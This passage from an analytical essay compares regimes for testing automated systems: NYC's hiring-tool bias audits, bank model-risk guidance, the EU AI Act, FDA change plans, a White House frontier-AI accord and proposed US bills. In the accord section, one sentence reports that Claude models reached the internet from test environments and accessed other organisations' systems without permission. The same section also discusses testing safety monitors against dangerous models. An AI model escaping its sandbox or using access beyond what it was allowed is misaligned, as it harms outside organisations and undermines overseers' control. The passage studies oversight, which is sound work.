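In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, including 14 audits and 12 notices from the 267 employers with open jobs in the city. Most of the employers came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the result may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

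The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no audit found broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an interview as much weight as the software's score may therefore need no audit, even if another employer using the same software does. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the score, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

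The possible compliance rate varies widely with how many of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covered. If 10% did, 14 audits would mean that about half of those employers complied with the duty to publish. If 60% did, fewer than one in ten complied.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is the study's clearest sign that the law changed how an employer used a tool, though it doesn't show whether the employer's other way of choosing candidates was fairer.

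The published results were almost all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit but didn't publish it. One employer posted a report with two low ratios but took it down before the students began their search. Its reason is unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool.

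Employers have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, so an employer that sees a 1% chance of paying the full amount faces an expected fine of about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected candidate sue for much more. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of employers overall. The reports also left out 20% of ratios because the group in question made up less than 2% of the data. This avoids noisy figures, but most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous groups.

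### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement ineffective. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, summarise it in detail. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits.)

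DCWP checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, or how the companies posted the results. Researchers and campaigners had identified all 32 because the companies had published audits, so neither count includes employers that used a tool and published nothing, which is a more obvious way to break the law.

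The city mostly relied on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 line never reached DCWP. Staff told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The low number of complaints gives that reply little support, since applicants can rarely tell how an employer uses its software and most of the test complaints never reached DCWP.

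DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use the city's technical experts. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate all 17 potential violations the Comptroller had found, so nobody has established how many were real.

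The agency has changed since that reply. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools and customer-service chatbots they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

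These changes make enforcement more likely, but they aren't evidence that more employers now comply. WilmerHale and DLA Piper have a reason to stress the risk, since they advise the companies that face it.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer covered by both this law and New York's has a practical reason to act on a poor bias audit, because the ratio that New York only requires it to publish may indicate conduct that Illinois prohibits.

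### How banks check their models

American bank supervisors have long relied more on people inside the bank who can object to a model than on publication. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, estimate losses and detect money laundering. Supervisors issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and broader guidance, known as SR 11-7, in 2011.

Under SR 11-7, people with no stake in a model's approval were supposed to validate it, and the bank was supposed to keep monitoring it and review it at least once a year. Control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict its use. If a model had significant faults, the bank was supposed to keep it out of use, or tightly limit its use, until it fixed them.

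One part of validation compares a model's forecasts with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 380 do. If the defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by only about 17, so the model would almost certainly be wrong. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand how large a gap, and under what conditions, will lead it to repair or restrict the model.

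Supervisors call the wider practice "effective challenge". A person who challenges a model needs the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get something changed. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed some evaluators whose coworkers launched a product despite known problems. These evaluators seem to have lacked that standing.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, and banks should still generally validate a model before its first use and monitor it afterwards. But how often they validate it now depends on its purpose, its method and any changes to it. When a model performs badly, the bank should consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding it, which is weaker than SR 11-7's advice to keep a seriously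 faulty model out of use.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The bulletin that accompanied the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring guidance. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

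There is a reasonable case for the softer approach, since a small bank gains little from a full yearly validation of a simple model that affects few decisions. But it could deprive validators at a large bank of a useful argument when the managers of a profitable business line want to keep a bad model.

The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore apply it to the model that scores loan applications but not to the chatbot that explains a refusal. The bank should still choose suitable controls for the chatbot. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, criticizes this approach for leaving bankers to answer the hardest questions themselves.

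Rapid change makes repeated testing more necessary, so it is a strange reason to leave out a system, though it may justify different tests. A bank can later check a loan model's forecasts against payment records, but those records won't show the many ways an explanation of a refusal can be wrong. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

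It is hard to tell how closely banks have followed any of this, because supervisors keep their findings about individual banks confidential and outsiders can't count how many models validators have restricted. The long history of bank supervision is therefore better evidence that the arrangement is practical than that it catches most bad models.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places most of the duty to test on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have several duties, including that they must set their metrics and thresholds before testing.

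Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the measure it used, in the instructions for users. After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs, following a written plan. Under Article 73, the provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. An employer that uses a hiring tool must monitor it. If the employer has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider.

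The Act doesn't say how accurate a hiring tool must be, so a provider could set a low threshold, meet it and truthfully declare the result. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that should make the duties more precise. Delays to those standards were a main reason for postponing the duties.

For most uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside assessment under other EU laws. A hiring tool sold in Paris will therefore need no outside assessment first, but an employer that relies on the same tool in New York needs an outside bias audit every year.

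European authorities will have more power than New York's once a tool is on sale. They will be able to demand documents and test data, order the provider to correct the tool, and have it withdrawn from the market. A large company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also leaves providers less room to avoid its requirements through definitions. A provider can decide that a system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk because, for example, it only does a narrow preparatory task. But this exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so most software that scores job candidates should still count as high-risk.

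The 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU's existing safety laws. Compliance with the high-risk rules therefore can't be measured yet. A system already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, which could give a vendor a reason to delay improvements.

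Customer service isn't on the high-risk list, so the shop wouldn't have to run any of these tests on its refund agent. The Act does require the agent to be designed so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

A medical device that learns from new data is difficult to regulate because an approval applies to the version the regulator reviewed. In the United States, a significant change normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since an amendment to device law in December 2022, a manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA does so, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

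The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts: a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The methods include the test data, measures and acceptance criteria. If a change fails the criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. A manufacturer that releases a change outside the plan may be selling a device without the authorisation it needs.

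Suppose a company wants to retrain its sepsis alarm every three months with new hospital records. Its plan might require testing each new version on 5,000 hospital stays from hospitals whose records weren't used for training. The company could release the version only if it detected at least 80% of sepsis cases in the test. If 350 of the stays involve sepsis, the measured rate has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a version that really detects 76% of cases could pass by luck. If the plan instead requires the whole range within the margin of error to be above 80%, the new version has to detect about 84% of the cases in the test. The second rule protects patients better but will also block more good updates.

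This arrangement comes closer to a release gate than the others described here. The threshold is in writing before the test, the manufacturer repeats the test for every planned change, and a failure stops the release. But the manufacturer runs the test itself and normally doesn't send the FDA the result before release, so the plan works only if the manufacturer's staff apply it honestly and the FDA inspects enough records to discourage cheating. The method also suits a narrow device better than a general agent, because the maker of a sepsis alarm can list the changes it expects, while the shop can't easily predict what a rented model's next version will do.

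The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale. A change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider defined it in advance and documented it in the initial one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on frontier models, the most capable AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

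1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

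Companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems. This expectation followed several incidents during testing, including four in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

The layers resemble the way banks divide responsibility for models, but no supervisor enforces the accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements and imposes no penalty on signatories that ignore it. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that advertised an outside audit it never had could still face a false advertising case like the one against Workado, but a company that skipped the audit and made no claim about it might not.

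The best argument for a voluntary agreement is that nobody yet knows exactly what a law should require. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A law written too early could make companies repeat a poor test for years. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord also appears to have had some effect, since Anthropic linked METR's new access to it.

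Desai, whose company Schellman sells AI assurance, criticises the accord because it doesn't define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews.

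Schellman would probably benefit from such rules, especially if they favoured established, accredited assessors. Still, the gap is real, and disclosing conflicts of interest would be a small burden. Requiring minimum qualifications is riskier while so few people can evaluate the most advanced models. Desai also warns that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

The third layer is also limited because an auditor can confirm that a company's monitoring works as designed without showing that it would catch a dangerous model. To show that, the auditor would have to test the monitoring against realistic failures, as the METR and Redwood researchers did at OpenAI.

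### The regimes compared

| Regime | What is tested | How often | By whom | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Every year | Outside auditor hired by the employer | The public, in a summary | No consequence under this law for a low ratio; fines for a missing audit or notice |
| US bank guidance (2026) | Design, accuracy and limits of models other than generative AI and agents | Usually before first use, then according to risk | Experts independent enough to be objective | The bank and its supervisors | The bank considers changes or limits; supervisors can act on unsafe practices |
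| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risks, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Before sale, after substantial changes, and by monitoring in use | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems | Authorities on request; users see the declared accuracy | Correction or withdrawal; possible fines |
| FDA change plans | Each planned change, against criteria in the plan | At every planned change | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and the FDA if it inspects | The manufacturer doesn't release the change |
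| White House accord | Whether the company's safety controls work | Monitoring throughout training and use | Internal team and outside evaluator | Board committee | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem; no penalty |

None of these regimes both publishes results and attaches consequences to bad ones. New York makes employers publish their results but lets them keep using a tool with a low impact ratio. The FDA's method stops a change that fails its tests, but the public may never learn of the failure. Requiring both publication and consequences seems possible for many products. A hiring law could set a ratio below which an employer must investigate the tool and either justify it or stop using it. The law could also require auditors to send every completed audit to the city, so that employers couldn't hide bad results by leaving them off their websites.

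Such a law would also need a wider definition of the tools it covers. Otherwise, an employer with a poor result could claim that the score was only one factor among several.

### What American lawmakers have proposed

Most of the new American proposals concern frontier models, not hiring tools or support agents. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it says about evaluation | Status |
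|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish their safety framework and say how far outside evaluators were involved | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent outside audits of frontier models every year | Passed by the legislature |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies set up a voluntary framework for frontier models before release | Signed in June 2026 |
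| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

ML Strategies, a government relations firm, calls the Illinois measure the first state requirement for annual third-party audits of frontier models. The measure goes further than California's law, which requires developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators but not to hire any. Illinois could still face New York's problem if the auditors' standards are loose or nobody checks their work.

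Congress has done much less. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of bills, listed only one as enacted by 3 August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That act deals with intimate images published without consent, not with testing AI systems.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the three federal proposals in the table. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. METR has no power to block models, and the accord doesn't give that power to anyone outside the company.

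The proposals differ in when the government would use that power. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a lack of good evidence could delay it. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the regulator could block a dangerous model, but without binding standards, developers would find it harder to predict which results would lead to a block. The regulator could adapt more easily to new risks, although developers would have more reason to call its decisions arbitrary.

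The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR's team, they wouldn't need the company's permission. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI recommended the benchmark SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation in less time than that. A law that named particular benchmarks could easily be out of date before the evaluators started work, so the regulator would need the power to replace its tests without waiting for Congress.
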